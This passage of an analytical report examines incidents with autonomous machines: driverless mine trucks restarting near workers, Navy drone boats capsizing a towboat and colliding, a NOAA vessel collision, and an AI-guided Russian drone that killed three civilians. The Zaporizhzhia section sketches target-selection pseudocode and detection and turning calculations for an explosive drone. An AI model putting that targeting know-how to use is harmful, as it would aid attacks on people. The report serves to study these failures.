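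It is unclear why the truck moved after detecting the obstacle. A person may have overridden the detection, but there is no public evidence that this happened at Christmas Creek. Workers at driverless mines routinely clear detected objects, and Pascoe and colleagues describe trucks at their mine that detected an earth bank, received an override and reversed over it.

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a narrow escape by two workers in Western Australia on December 29, 2019. A communications trailer failed and two driverless trucks stopped, so the mine sent the workers to drive them away by hand. The trucks had stopped because crewed vehicles nearby had lost their radio link, and the system was keeping a protective zone around those vehicles. Staff believed the trucks themselves had lost the link. They then deactivated the vehicles in the area. When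 the last zone disappeared, both trucks sounded their horns twice, resumed their last command and drove forward. One worker got into the cab of one truck and took control, while the other moved aside as the second truck drove past.

This resembles the TuSimple crash, in which a truck also carried out an earlier command after an interruption. But an age limit on commands might not have helped here, because the assignments were still valid and the trucks were working as designed. There was no rule keeping a truck stopped after an outage until someone had checked that nobody was near it, and the trucks could not detect a person about to climb aboard.

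A similar accident happened at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland in August 2023. An excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground during a communications outage and left the cab. The operator was on the way back when the link returned and a driverless truck, already in position for loading, began reversing toward the excavator. The operator could not move the boom out of the way in time, and the truck damaged one of the boom's hydraulic cylinders. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023) recorded no injuries. The inspectorate asked mines whether an alarm sounds before trucks restart, whether operators must first confirm by radio that they are ready, and whether a sensor could detect an empty excavator seat.

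Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, said that the equipment had no defects and that mine operators were responsible for safe procedures, according to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* in Australia's Mining Monthly. Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union called the incident a failure of safety systems and wanted the state's mining safety law updated to cover autonomous machines. Both men may be right. If a truck can start reversing while a person is on foot nearby even though every part works as intended, its design is unsuitable for a pit where people sometimes leave their cabs.

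### The dispute at Escondida

In August 2025, a workers' union at Escondida in Chile, the world's largest copper mine, said that a driverless truck had collided with a shovel, a large digging machine, on August 25 and that another truck had overturned the week before. BHP, which runs the mine, replied that one of the incidents had happened in March. It said the shovel collision had put nobody in danger and was still under internal investigation, Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues reported in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*.

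BHP had announced a month earlier that 33 trucks and eight drills at one part of the mine were fully autonomous. It said it had "totally eliminated" people's exposure when material moves in the open pit. The union's head, Patricio Tapia, objected that workers still do other jobs near the trucks, such as maintaining roads. The water cart driver at Jimblebar was doing that kind of work, which supports his objection. But the union has often criticized BHP and gone on strike during contract negotiations, and it reported no injuries. Neither side's account shows whether the software, the ground or a person caused the accidents.

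### One mine's incident records

The most detailed study of such incidents began as Todd Pascoe's doctoral thesis at Curtin University, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020). He compared the causes of incidents at one Western Australian mine with the experiences of people who worked alongside the trucks. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz cover the incident records in a 2022 article. They do not name the mine, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify it as Jimblebar.

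Pascoe took reports from the mine's database for the financial years 2014 to 2018, when the mine was replacing its drivers. He read and coded 1,223 of them by hand to establish whether a haul truck was involved, who or what was driving, and what the hazard was. At first he searched only for health and safety incidents and could not find some driverless cases he already knew about. The mine had filed a significant portion of them as "financial". He widened the search and found 998 truck incidents.

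| | Crewed trucks | Driverless trucks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Incidents per million hours driven | 968 | 866 |
| Incidents filed as injuries | 136 | 3 |
| Contact with another machine | 135 | 33 |
| Failure to give way to another truck | 74 | 0 |
| Slides (crewed) or lane breaches (driverless) | 20 | 190 |

The overall rate was only about 11 percent lower for driverless trucks, but the kinds of incident were very different. The most common hazard was inattentive drivers for crewed trucks and road conditions for driverless ones. Many injuries in crewed trucks were to the back, neck and shoulders, caused by rough roads, long hours in the seat and heavy loads dropping into the tray. Driverless trucks left their lanes when they braked hard on wet ground, lost their network connection or suddenly detected an object. Some of the difference in the last row may come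 from record-keeping, since software can log every lane departure, while a driver who drifts a little has no reason to report it.

The rates and totals imply about 585,000 hours of crewed driving and 499,000 of driverless driving. Per hour, driverless trucks therefore had about 70 percent fewer contacts with other machines, and crewed trucks had nearly 40 times as many recorded injuries. The three injuries recorded for driverless trucks were a shoulder hurt while refueling, an injury during truck testing and a hand caught in a rotating lidar. The count is incomplete because it omits the water cart driver, who was injured at the same mine during the same years, perhaps because the collision was put in a different category.

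The figures behind the most quoted result are also inconsistent. Pascoe and colleagues report that the mine's incident rate for all its haul trucks fell by 91 percent over the period, and both Haight and Burgess-Limerick and the Sustainable Minerals Institute's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) repeat this as evidence for automation. The annual rates were 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51 per million hours, but the article gives the average for the whole period as 921, which is higher than any of them. Either some of the numbers are wrong or the two calculations count hours differently. Nearly all of the fall also came in the final year, and a tenfold drop in one year could easily reflect a change in reporting as well as in safety.

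### Are driverless trucks safer than crewed ones?

Autonomous mining trucks are probably safer than crewed ones, at least for collisions. BHP reported 75 percent fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar than at its mines without autonomous trucks, which is close to the difference in Pascoe's data. Rio Tinto, another large mining company, recorded about 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at autonomous sites and 2.76 at crewed ones. These are the companies' own figures. Haight and Burgess-Limerick caution that most of Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are in Australia, so they may differ from its other mines in ways besides automation.

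Driverless trucks remove the risk of a driver falling asleep. In the first eight months of 2023, Queensland's coal mines mentioned a microsleep, a brief involuntary lapse into sleep, in reports of 25 serious incidents in which heavy equipment collided or moved unexpectedly. Four-fifths of the workers involved were operating dump trucks, according to the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for incidents internationally and describe no death caused by a driverless haul truck. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because even crewed trucks in Western Australia could go several years without a death. The state had five fatal haul truck accidents between 2000 and 2012, or about one every two and a half years. They also describe a plausible way for someone to die. In January 2018, the driver of a light vehicle failed to give way and passed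 less than ten meters from a driverless truck, which had braked to a stop. They suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop, but it might not have stopped on a wet road.

### How much of the record is unpublished

Most driverless truck incidents at Jimblebar have no public summary. In a separate article for the World Safety Organization's *World Safety Journal* (2022), Pascoe, McGough and Jansz counted only six significant driverless truck incidents made public in Western Australia since 2014. The regulator's database contains short summaries of 53 incidents involving autonomous trucks at all the state's mines over more than 11 years. Pascoe found 432 at Jimblebar alone in about five years. Even if all 53 summaries had come from that mine, 379 of its incidents, or 88 percent, would have no public summary. Many of these were minor, but a truck that slides out of its lane with nobody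 nearby can be a warning of a fatal accident.

The published summaries are often only a few sentences long and seldom explain why a machine failed to detect an obstacle, but regulators can publish much more. After a semi-autonomous bulldozer hit a crewed excavator at the Wilpinjong coal mine in May 2019, the New South Wales Department of Planning, Industry and Environment published a full investigation, *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019). Investigators found that the bulldozer kept pushing for about 14 seconds as it tried to reach its programmed position, while its remote supervisor was busy with a fault on another machine.

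Information from other countries is even scarcer. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found detailed incident descriptions only in Australia. They also searched 91,957 reports of injuries and near misses at US mines from 2010 to 2020 and found none that involved automated mining equipment.

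## The US Navy drone boats that capsized a support boat and collided, 2025

On June 23, 2025, a US Navy drone boat in a California harbor started driving itself while it was still tied to the boat towing it, and overturned that boat. The accident threw a man into the water but did not seriously injure him. People were working next to a machine they believed was switched off, as they were at the mines where trucks restarted after an outage. In July, another drone boat ran over a stalled one during a naval test off the California coast. Neither boat had a crew.

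Both accidents involved the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC, a 16-foot uncrewed speedboat made by BlackSea Technologies. The U.S. Navy awarded a production contract for it in July 2024. By August 2025 BlackSea had delivered more than 100, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). The boat can carry 1,000 pounds of equipment for work ranging from surveying to attacks, and can run under remote control or by itself.

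The harbor test was part of Replicator, a $1 billion Pentagon program begun in 2023 that was supposed to deliver thousands of air and sea drones by August 2025. The war in Ukraine had shown how much damage cheap sea drones can do, but the American plan was harder to carry out. Reuters reported on August 20, 2025, that Ukraine's boats are mostly remote-controlled and cost about $250,000 each. The United States wants boats that cost up to a few million dollars each and move in swarms without human command, which makes them much more dependent on software.

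### Three minutes in Channel Islands Harbor

Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives the fullest account of the June accident, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled ...* (2026). The Navy was testing two companies' software for driving the GARCs that day, one from the defense contractor L3Harris and the other from the start-up Anduril. Crewed support boats were to tow the drones out to sea, so the drones' engines were in neutral and their autonomous mode was off.

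At about 3:28 p.m., one of the drones running L3Harris's software lurched forward. Its autonomous mode had come on, and in that mode it had to stay 80 meters (262 feet) from every other object. It raced off with the rope still attached, sped up and slowed down several times, and then swung back and forth in an arc across the front of the towboat. The captain had no way to take control of it. The towboat capsized and threw him into the water.

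The drone then turned around and came quickly toward the overturned boat. A second captain, who was towing another GARC, put his boat between the drone and the man in the water. A third towboat picked the man up about three minutes after the drone first moved, and he declined medical attention.

### A rule the boat could not obey

Keeping 80 meters from everything, as the software required, is a sensible precaution for a fast boat in open water but makes no sense for one under tow. Nobody has published the length of the towrope, but if it was 20 meters, the drone was always at least 60 meters too close to the towboat.

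L3Harris has not published its control program either, but a simple version shows how such a contradiction can affect a boat. In this version, the software sets the engine's thrust in proportion to how far the boat falls short of 80 meters from an obstacle, so that thrust = k(80 − d), where d is the distance in meters and k is a constant. A free boat that starts 20 meters away begins with a thrust of 60k, which drops to zero as the boat moves out to 80 meters. A boat tied to the obstacle by a 20-meter rope also begins at 60k, but it can't move farther away, so its thrust never falls below three-quarters of the formula's maximum. Some controllers also add power the longer an error persists, and they would make the boat pull harder and harder.

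The rope may also explain the strange path. Once it is taut, a boat pulling away can only move sideways, along a circle around the point where the rope is attached. With 20 meters of rope, a half circle from one side of the towboat to the other is about 63 meters long, and a boat doing 10 knots covers it in about 12 seconds. A small boat can withstand a strong pull from ahead but tips over much more easily when the pull comes from the side. Tug crews call this danger girting.

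The captain could have done little with his own boat. If he had steered toward the drone to slacken the rope, the software would presumably have detected an approaching object and steered the drone away again. The harbor made things worse because the 80-meter rule covered all objects, including the banks. Even an untethered drone could not have complied in a channel less than 160 meters wide, where no point is 80 meters from both banks.

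The drone's final run at the capsized boat is harder to explain, since it broke the rule that seems to have caused the earlier events. Manson writes that the reasons are still unclear. Perhaps the drone was avoiding something else, such as another towboat, or its sensors missed the overturned hull lying low in the water. Accounts of the capsizing differ slightly. The Maritime Executive wrote that the drone hit the support boat, while the Navy said the drone accelerated past it. The Navy's version better fits Manson's description, in which the drone's erratic movements turned the towboat over.

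A check at activation could have prevented all of this. If the software had blocked activation when anything was closer than 80 meters, the drone would have stayed in neutral throughout the tow. The TuSimple truck lacked a similar check.

### Three accounts of the cause

Within about a week, a Navy spokesperson said a preliminary investigation indicated that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had produced the command, and would not confirm that the boat was a GARC.

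Manson reports that a safety investigation traced the problem to a message an operator on the dock had accidentally sent the drone. It disabled a safety lock meant to keep the boat from entering autonomous mode. She calls this a "fat-finger mistake", meaning someone pressed the wrong thing.

Reuters also reported a third account, from an anonymous source with direct knowledge of the accidents. The source attributed both the June and July accidents to a mix of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software.

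The Navy's "inadvertent command" is almost certainly the dock operator's message, though the Navy left out who sent it. The first two accounts differ on what the command did. The Navy says it turned on the engine, while Manson says it removed a lock. Even with the lock removed, something had to switch the drone into autonomous mode and put its engine in gear, and Manson says only that the mode had "somehow turned on".

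The communication failure that Reuters reported could fill this gap. The autonomy software might have sent a request for control earlier, and the boat might have stored it and carried it out as soon as the lock was removed. That would closely resemble the old steering command in the TuSimple truck. Or the two systems might have had conflicting information about whether the boat was ready to drive. These are guesses, and a single message may instead have both removed the lock and started the boat.

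The three accounts can all be true, but they are not equally well supported. The mistaken command appears in both the Navy's statement and Manson's report of the safety investigation. Only one anonymous source reported the communication failure. That source was describing two accidents together, and the failure may have mattered mainly in July.

L3Harris told Manson that the operator was not an L3Harris employee, and that its software had shown it could control a mix of uncrewed craft from different manufacturers. Neither statement explains why the software kept driving against a rope. The operator's mistake let the software take over, but the operator did not tell the drone to cross in front of the towboat or turn back toward the captain. The software initiated those maneuvers, so the accident was a decision failure, even though the rule behind it was apparently a fixed number rather than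 learned.

### What changed afterward

The Navy halted the exercise for a safety review with everyone involved and said it was adding safety procedures. According to Manson, the boats also got a physical button to block accidental commands of this kind, and they now prominently display their current mode. Competing companies agreed to share safety lessons.

The button is probably the most useful of these changes. If someone has to operate it on the boat itself, a mistake on the dock can no longer release the drone unless someone else also makes a mistake. The display also helps, because a towboat captain who can see that the drone has changed mode may have a few seconds to react. But the captain in June needed a way to cut the drone's engine or drop the rope, and none of the reported fixes provides one. They also leave the 80-meter rule unchanged, so a drone that enters autonomous mode under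 tow for some other reason could do the same thing again.

Manson thinks the problems with Replicator are too deep to solve with another button or two. She writes that at the time of the accident, the people behind the program were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat, let alone having one coordinate with others in an attack. Replicator delivered hundreds of drones by its August deadline, not the promised thousands.

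In July 2026 the Navy confirmed the first live-fire training exercise with a GARC, according to *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026). A mistaken mode change matters much more on an armed boat, whatever Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons requires before the boat may fire.

### The collision in July

The July test was meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats. One of them stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second boat hit it on the starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash, which two of its sources confirmed. Its reporters also matched the landscape to terrain imagery, and the boat's shape and name, GARC-096, to known pictures.

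In the clip, according to The Maritime Executive, a gray boat is drifting when a black one approaches fast from the right. The black boat hits a wave, rises out of the water, rides over the front of the gray boat and seems to continue on its course. From their appearance, the gray boat was a Corsair, made by BlackSea's competitor Saronic, and the black one was a GARC.

The GARC's failure to avoid the stalled Corsair was more serious than the stall itself. Boats often break down, and the rules of navigation require every vessel to keep a proper lookout so that it can avoid those that can't move. The GARC either did not detect the Corsair, or detected it and did not avoid it. If it was traveling at 30 knots, it covered the last 80 meters in about five seconds. A boat following the distance rule from the June test would have had to turn before then.

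The reason it didn't turn is unclear. The boats may have relied on messages to track one another, and the stalled boat may have stopped sending them. Mines guard against this problem by stopping driverless trucks near a vehicle that has stopped sending messages. A lost message would fit the communication breakdowns that Reuters' source described, but it is equally possible that a sensor failed, or that the operators left the GARC on a course toward a boat they knew had stalled.

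It is also uncertain whether software was steering. Reuters calls the boats autonomous and its source partly blames software, but the GARC can also run by remote control, and the Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The collision was probably a decision failure, but the evidence is weaker than for the June accident, for which there are descriptions of the boat's operating mode and the rule it was following.

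### The paused contract

After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The timing suggests the accidents were the reason, but the Pentagon did not answer questions about the pause. Reuters also did not establish that L3Harris's software was controlling either boat in July. L3Harris executive Toby Magsig said the company "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product.

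The Navy office that buys drone boats was already in trouble. When it celebrated a successful demonstration of the software that controls BlackSea's boats in April 2025, a senior Pentagon aide replied publicly that he had "a feeling that there are changes in this program's future". Before either accident, the Navy removed the office's head, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, after its inspector general substantiated a complaint against him. By August the office was under review because of a series of setbacks, and four people told Reuters that the Navy might restructure it or shut it down.

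In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Robotic Autonomous Systems*, a summary of its work on the Navy's autonomous systems. The summary criticizes inconsistent leadership, shifting priorities and unclear responsibilities. GAO also thought the Navy was developing these systems too slowly and recommended quicker cycles of building and improving them. The findings come from a classified report of March 2025, so they predate both accidents and do not address their causes. Still, unclear responsibilities could plausibly cause trouble when one company builds a boat, another writes the software that drives it, and a third party's operator holds the controls on the dock.

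There appears to be no public investigation report on either accident. The Navy has officially explained the June accident only in a few sentences from a spokesperson, and has given no official explanation of the July accident.

### Anduril's failed tests

Anduril, whose software the Navy was also testing in the harbor in June, had a failure at sea a month earlier. The Navy was trying to launch about 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. According to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically went idle. They became a potential hazard to the other vessels in the exercise, and crews worked until 9 a.m. the next day to tow them to shore. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of idled boats at more than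 a dozen, so the fault may not have affected all of them.

When a drone boat's software can't determine what to do, going idle is much safer than accelerating while attached to a tow rope. But an idle boat is still a hazard, as the Corsair's collision showed two months later. Unlike a truck stopped in a closed mine, it drifts, and other vessels have to notice it.

The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but in a follow-up report four sailors complained of safety violations and misleading guidance from Anduril's representatives. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration immediately.

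Several of Anduril's other products failed in 2025, not all of them because of software:

- In January, a Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter, spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem.
- In the summer, a mechanical problem damaged the engine of Fury, an uncrewed fighter jet, on the ground. In August a test of Anvil, a drone that intercepts other drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. *Anduril’s autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* describes both.
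- In November, an Altius strike drone fell 8,000 feet into the ground at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A second one spiraled down soon afterward in a separate test. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* took this from an Air Force test summary and gave no cause for either crash.

The rotor and engine problems are ordinary mechanical faults. The Altius crashes could have been software failures, but there is no public evidence that they were. Only the incident with the idled boats clearly involved a software fault, and no one was hurt in it.

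Anduril replied in a blog post that it does fail "a lot" and that failing is how it improves its products. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests ...* that the company accused its critics of cherry-picking a few incidents from thousands of tests a year. It said the boats were towed because of a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed. It also argued that an "85 percent solution" now is worth far more to soldiers than a perfect one that comes too late. A Semafor columnist wrote in *Anduril CEO incumbent defense contractors are fighting dirty* that if failed tests are the biggest complaint about Anduril, the company is doing very well.

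Much of this is reasonable. A company that never had a failed test would probably not be testing hard enough, and it is far better to find a fault off California than in a war. But Anduril's numbers don't show how reliable its products are. A spokesperson told Reuters that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but didn't say how those flights went, and Reuters could not find out how many had failed. The argument for frequent testing also doesn't address the sailors' complaint, which was partly that the company had given them bad guidance. Tests can fail often without hurting anyone if the people nearby know what the machine may do and can avoid it or shut it down, but the towboat captain in June could do none of these things.

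### The official inquiry into a civilian boat

The National Transportation Safety Board has published a full investigation of one American drone boat collision, which involved a civilian research vessel owned by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) rather than a Navy boat. On August 10, 2024, the vessel collided with a 45-foot pleasure boat on Lake Erie, about six miles from Monroe, Michigan, and became stuck in one of the larger boat's propeller units. One person suffered a minor injury. The research vessel, worth about $186,000, was a total loss.

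*NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) describes the findings the board released on October 27, 2026. The uncrewed boat was nearly 16 feet long, but only about a foot of its hull showed above the water. Nearby boats were unlikely to detect it on their instruments, and it had no horn. It was set to return to preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. It could not judge the traffic around it or get out of the way, so it depended on a remote pilot on shore, who was monitoring it only passively. The investigators concluded that the boat effectively had no proper lookout.

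The software made no decision about the other boat, so this was hardly a decision failure. It was doing its one simple job, and the people who put it on a busy lake had not made up for its inability to avoid other boats. The GARC in July, by contrast, may have been a boat that was supposed to avoid others by itself and did not.

The board found that no industry-wide standards covered the visibility of uncrewed vessels or how they should avoid collisions in US inland and territorial waters. It asked the Coast Guard to develop such standards and put them into federal regulations. It also told NOAA to match its remote monitoring to how much each boat can do by itself, where it is operating and which mode it is in.

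## The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, 2026

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian attack drone flew into a wall in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine, and exploded, killing three civilians. According to Ukrainian investigators, no pilot was steering it, and its software was supposed to pick the final target by itself.

This case is harder to judge than the others. Russia sent the drone to blow something up, so it might have killed people even if it had worked perfectly. The investigators also belong to one side in the war and had to work from wreckage.

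### The attack

The attack first looked like another drone strike. Russian forces had been attacking gas stations in the city since the morning, according to УНН's *росіяни від ранку атакують АЗС у Запоріжжі, є постраждалі* (2026). An early report, KP.UA's *РФ знову атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі*, listed one woman dead and ten people injured. By evening, the emergency service counted two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy (Шподарева, 2026, *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*). Both counts total eleven, so one of the injured had probably died. The death toll later rose to three.

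Ivan Fedorov, the head of the regional administration, said the drone hit the grounds of a gas station and damaged cars there, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026). The article also listed strikes on a meat plant, a factory, a parcel office and an apartment building in the city over the previous four days. The United Nations estimated that 437 civilians were killed and 2,610 injured across Ukraine that month, the highest monthly toll since May 2022, according to JURIST's *UN humanitarian chief warns increased drone use against civilians threatens Ukraine* (2026).

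The role of AI became widely known on August 24, when The New York Times published an investigation by Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Kramer reported that the drone crashed into a wall while flying toward a gas station that its operators had programmed as its destination. Once it was close, the software was to choose the exact target, "most likely propane tanks". The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Bubynets died in hospital, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026).

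Accounts differ on where the drone exploded. Fedorov put the impact on the station's grounds, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes a drone that failed to get around a nearby building. Both could be right if the wall it hit stood at the edge of the station. Staples's *The AI drone that killed on its own* (2026) says the drone missed the propane tanks. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the drone hit the wall before reaching the tanks, and nobody has shown that it had found them by then.

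Ukrainian specialists had seen this kind of drone before. On July 1 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert known as "Flash" who advises the defense minister, described a Molniya ("Lightning"), a cheap Russian drone resembling a model airplane, that had a camera and a computer but no control antenna. According to InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026), he had seen the same arrangement in the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous. Two days later, according to 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026), he warned that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors didn't work on them. Such detectors usually pick up the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which these drones lacked.

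### From a camera image to a target

Drones in this war have used image recognition for years, but mostly to finish an attack that a person had set up. A pilot picks a vehicle on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it during the last few seconds, when jamming often cuts the radio link. Russia introduced this kind of machine vision with the Lancet-3 drone in the second half of 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In the Zaporizhzhia attack, by the Ukrainian account, a person chose the gas station, but the software had to choose which object there to hit.

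Russia has not published its program, but the usual method is well known. Engineers show a neural network thousands of pictures in which someone has marked the objects of interest. The trained network can then draw boxes around similar objects in a new image, and it gives each box a label and a score between 0 and 1. A very simple attack program might look like this:

```
for each camera image:
    find all boxes labeled "propane tank" with a score above 0.6
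    if there are any:
        steer toward the one with the highest score
    otherwise:
        keep flying to the programmed location
```

The program steers by comparing the middle of the chosen box with the middle of the image. If the box is too far left, the drone turns left. The program repeats this many times a second, which brings the drone to the target without measuring distance.

The software has very little time for all this. If the camera has a 90-degree field of view, its image covers a strip 2D meters wide at a distance of D meters. If that image is 640 pixels wide, a tank 3 meters long takes up 640 × 3/(2D) = 960/D pixels, or about 5 pixels at 200 meters and 10 at 100 meters. Detectors do badly on objects only a few pixels across, so this drone might not recognize a tank until it was about 100 meters away. At an assumed speed of 25 meters per second, it would reach the tank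 four seconds later.

### Wrong object, missed object, people nearby

In an attack like this, the software can choose the wrong object. Suppose a tank in deep shadow scores only 0.55 and a white van beside it scores 0.65 as a "propane tank". The program above attacks the van. If its designers raise the minimum score to 0.8, it makes fewer such mistakes but also ignores more real tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that this drone's software had trained in virtual reality. Virtual training is cheap and safe, but simulated tanks may be cleaner and better lit than real ones, which makes a robustness failure more likely. Defenders can also cause the error on purpose with dummy targets, a countermeasure covered in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026).

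There is no evidence that the software made a wrong choice on July 6. If it was steering the drone toward propane tanks at the station its operators had selected, it was aiming at the kind of target it was trained for.

The drone can also choose the right target and fail to reach it, and this error best fits the crash into the wall. The program above steers toward a tank but has no instructions about obstacles in between, and a single camera doesn't directly measure the distance to a wall. A small airplane also can't stop or turn sharply. In a level turn its radius is r = v²/(g tan φ), where v is its speed, g the acceleration of gravity and φ the angle at which it banks. At 25 meters per second and a steep bank of 45 degrees, r is 64 meters. To move ten meters sideways, it has to start turning about 36 meters before the wall, or 1.4 seconds before impact, not counting the time it needs to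 roll into the turn. Such a drone could easily hit a building that hides the gas station until the last moment. Wind, or an error in following the programmed route, could also have put it into the wall before it looked for a tank.

Finally, the drone can hit the right object and still kill the people next to it. A detector reports only the kinds of object it was trained to report. If "person" isn't among them, a crowd around the tank doesn't change the score. Even if it is, someone has to write a rule that makes the drone turn away. With the camera assumed above, a person half a meter wide spans less than two pixels at 100 meters, so the drone could commit to a tank before it could reliably detect anyone beside it. A better camera would help only if the attacker wanted to spare the people.

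Nobody has reported such a rule in the Zaporizhzhia drone. It would also have been odd to include one, since local air defense officials say Russia has been aiming its experimental drones at military recruitment centers and at fuel pumps and propane tanks in gas stations, where people are likely to be. Kramer reports that it isn't clear why Russia chose these targets for its tests.

### What the wreckage proves

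The Ukrainian account rests on several findings, most of which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out in a useful list. They are not equally strong.

The drones had no antenna for communicating with an operator, and the group of about six that included the fatal one sent no radio signals. This practically rules out a pilot steering by radio. Some drones in Ukraine receive commands through a fiber-optic cable, but that leaves behind a spool and a long thread, and no account mentions either. Even without a pilot, the drone may not have chosen its own target, because it could have flown to a location that someone programmed before launch, as many Russian drones do.

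Investigators also found Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition in flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. By itself it seems fairly weak proof, because it can do many other jobs. When Ukraine's military intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile, it said only that this "may indicate" the use of AI (*War&Sanctions*, 2026).

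The data inside the computer is much better evidence. Ukrainian officials said they could read it because the module was not encrypted. They found images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course. They also examined code that they said showed which types of target the drone had been trained to recognize and attack, such as propane tanks. Only the target code points directly to a weapon that selects targets, because a drone flying to a fixed point could also use terrain images.

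| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No control antenna and no radio signals | No pilot was steering by radio | Whether the drone was to choose a target or fly to a fixed point |
| Jetson Orin computer | The drone could run image recognition | Which programs it ran |
| Stored terrain images | The drone could navigate by landmarks | How it was to select its final target |
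| Code with types of target | The software could look for objects such as propane tanks | Whether it had recognized one on July 6 |
| Impact on a wall | The drone did not reach its target | Whether navigation, recognition or steering failed |

To learn what the software decided in the last seconds, investigators would need the camera images or a log of the boxes and scores from that time. Officials have not said that they recovered either. A truck company can usually download such records after a crash. Designers of a drone built to explode have no reason to make it store them, and the explosion may well destroy any that it does store.

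There is also some doubt about which drone the evidence came from. Ukrainian officials showed Times reporters the wreckage of two drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the computers inside. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed three people does not appear in the article. Kramer writes that the forensic team did examine debris from the deadly strike, and that the unencrypted computer came from "the Zaporizhzhia attack". But it would be a little surprising if a computer survived the explosion in a readable state, and Russian drones attacked more than one gas station that day. If the code came from another Molniya in the same group, it would be good but indirect evidence about the fatal drone.

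Later accounts have made the evidence look stronger than it is. Staples shows a photograph of an Nvidia module captioned as coming from a wrecked Russian drone, but the accompanying link leads to an article in The Register about a Russian missile, published ten days before the Times investigation. A summary labelled as AI-generated in the OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". According to the Ukrainian account, people selected the station and the drone hit a wall.

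Very likely no human was steering the drone, and its software was quite likely designed to choose a target. It is unknown whether the software had chosen one when the drone crashed, or what it was. An outside examination of the drone's computer would help. Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that investigates weapons, has examined other downed Russian drones, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

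### Can a death in a deliberate attack be an accident?

The collision with the wall was almost certainly unintended, since it wasted the drone without damaging a propane tank. An engineer on the Russian side would presumably treat it as a failure and try to fix it.

The deaths were still not accidental in the ordinary sense, because somebody loaded a drone with explosives and sent it to a gas station in a city. A gunman who misses his target and kills a bystander can't call it an accident either. After another Russian attack, Denise Brown, the UN humanitarian coordinator in Ukraine, said that intentionally attacking civilians or civilian objects is a war crime (UN News, 2023). Launching an attack knowing that it would do disproportionate harm to civilians is also a war crime. A gas station can become a lawful target if an army depends on it, but the attacker must still weigh the likely civilian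 deaths, and Ukrainian officials describe the targets of these drones as civilian.

Calling the case an "AI accident" could therefore shift blame from the people who planned the attack to a minicomputer. Whoever chose the gas station made the most important decision, and would have made it even if a human had piloted the drone. The TuSimple crash had the opposite problem, because the company blamed people for something its software had done.

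The distinction also affects what counts as an improvement. A more reliable truck is safer for everyone, but a more reliable version of this drone would have hit the propane tanks, and the fire might have killed more than three people. On July 9 a Russian drone did set fire to a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, destroying the building and several cars. ForUA's *Вибухи у Запоріжжі* (2026) reports that one person died and at least three were injured, but does not say how the operators guided the drone.

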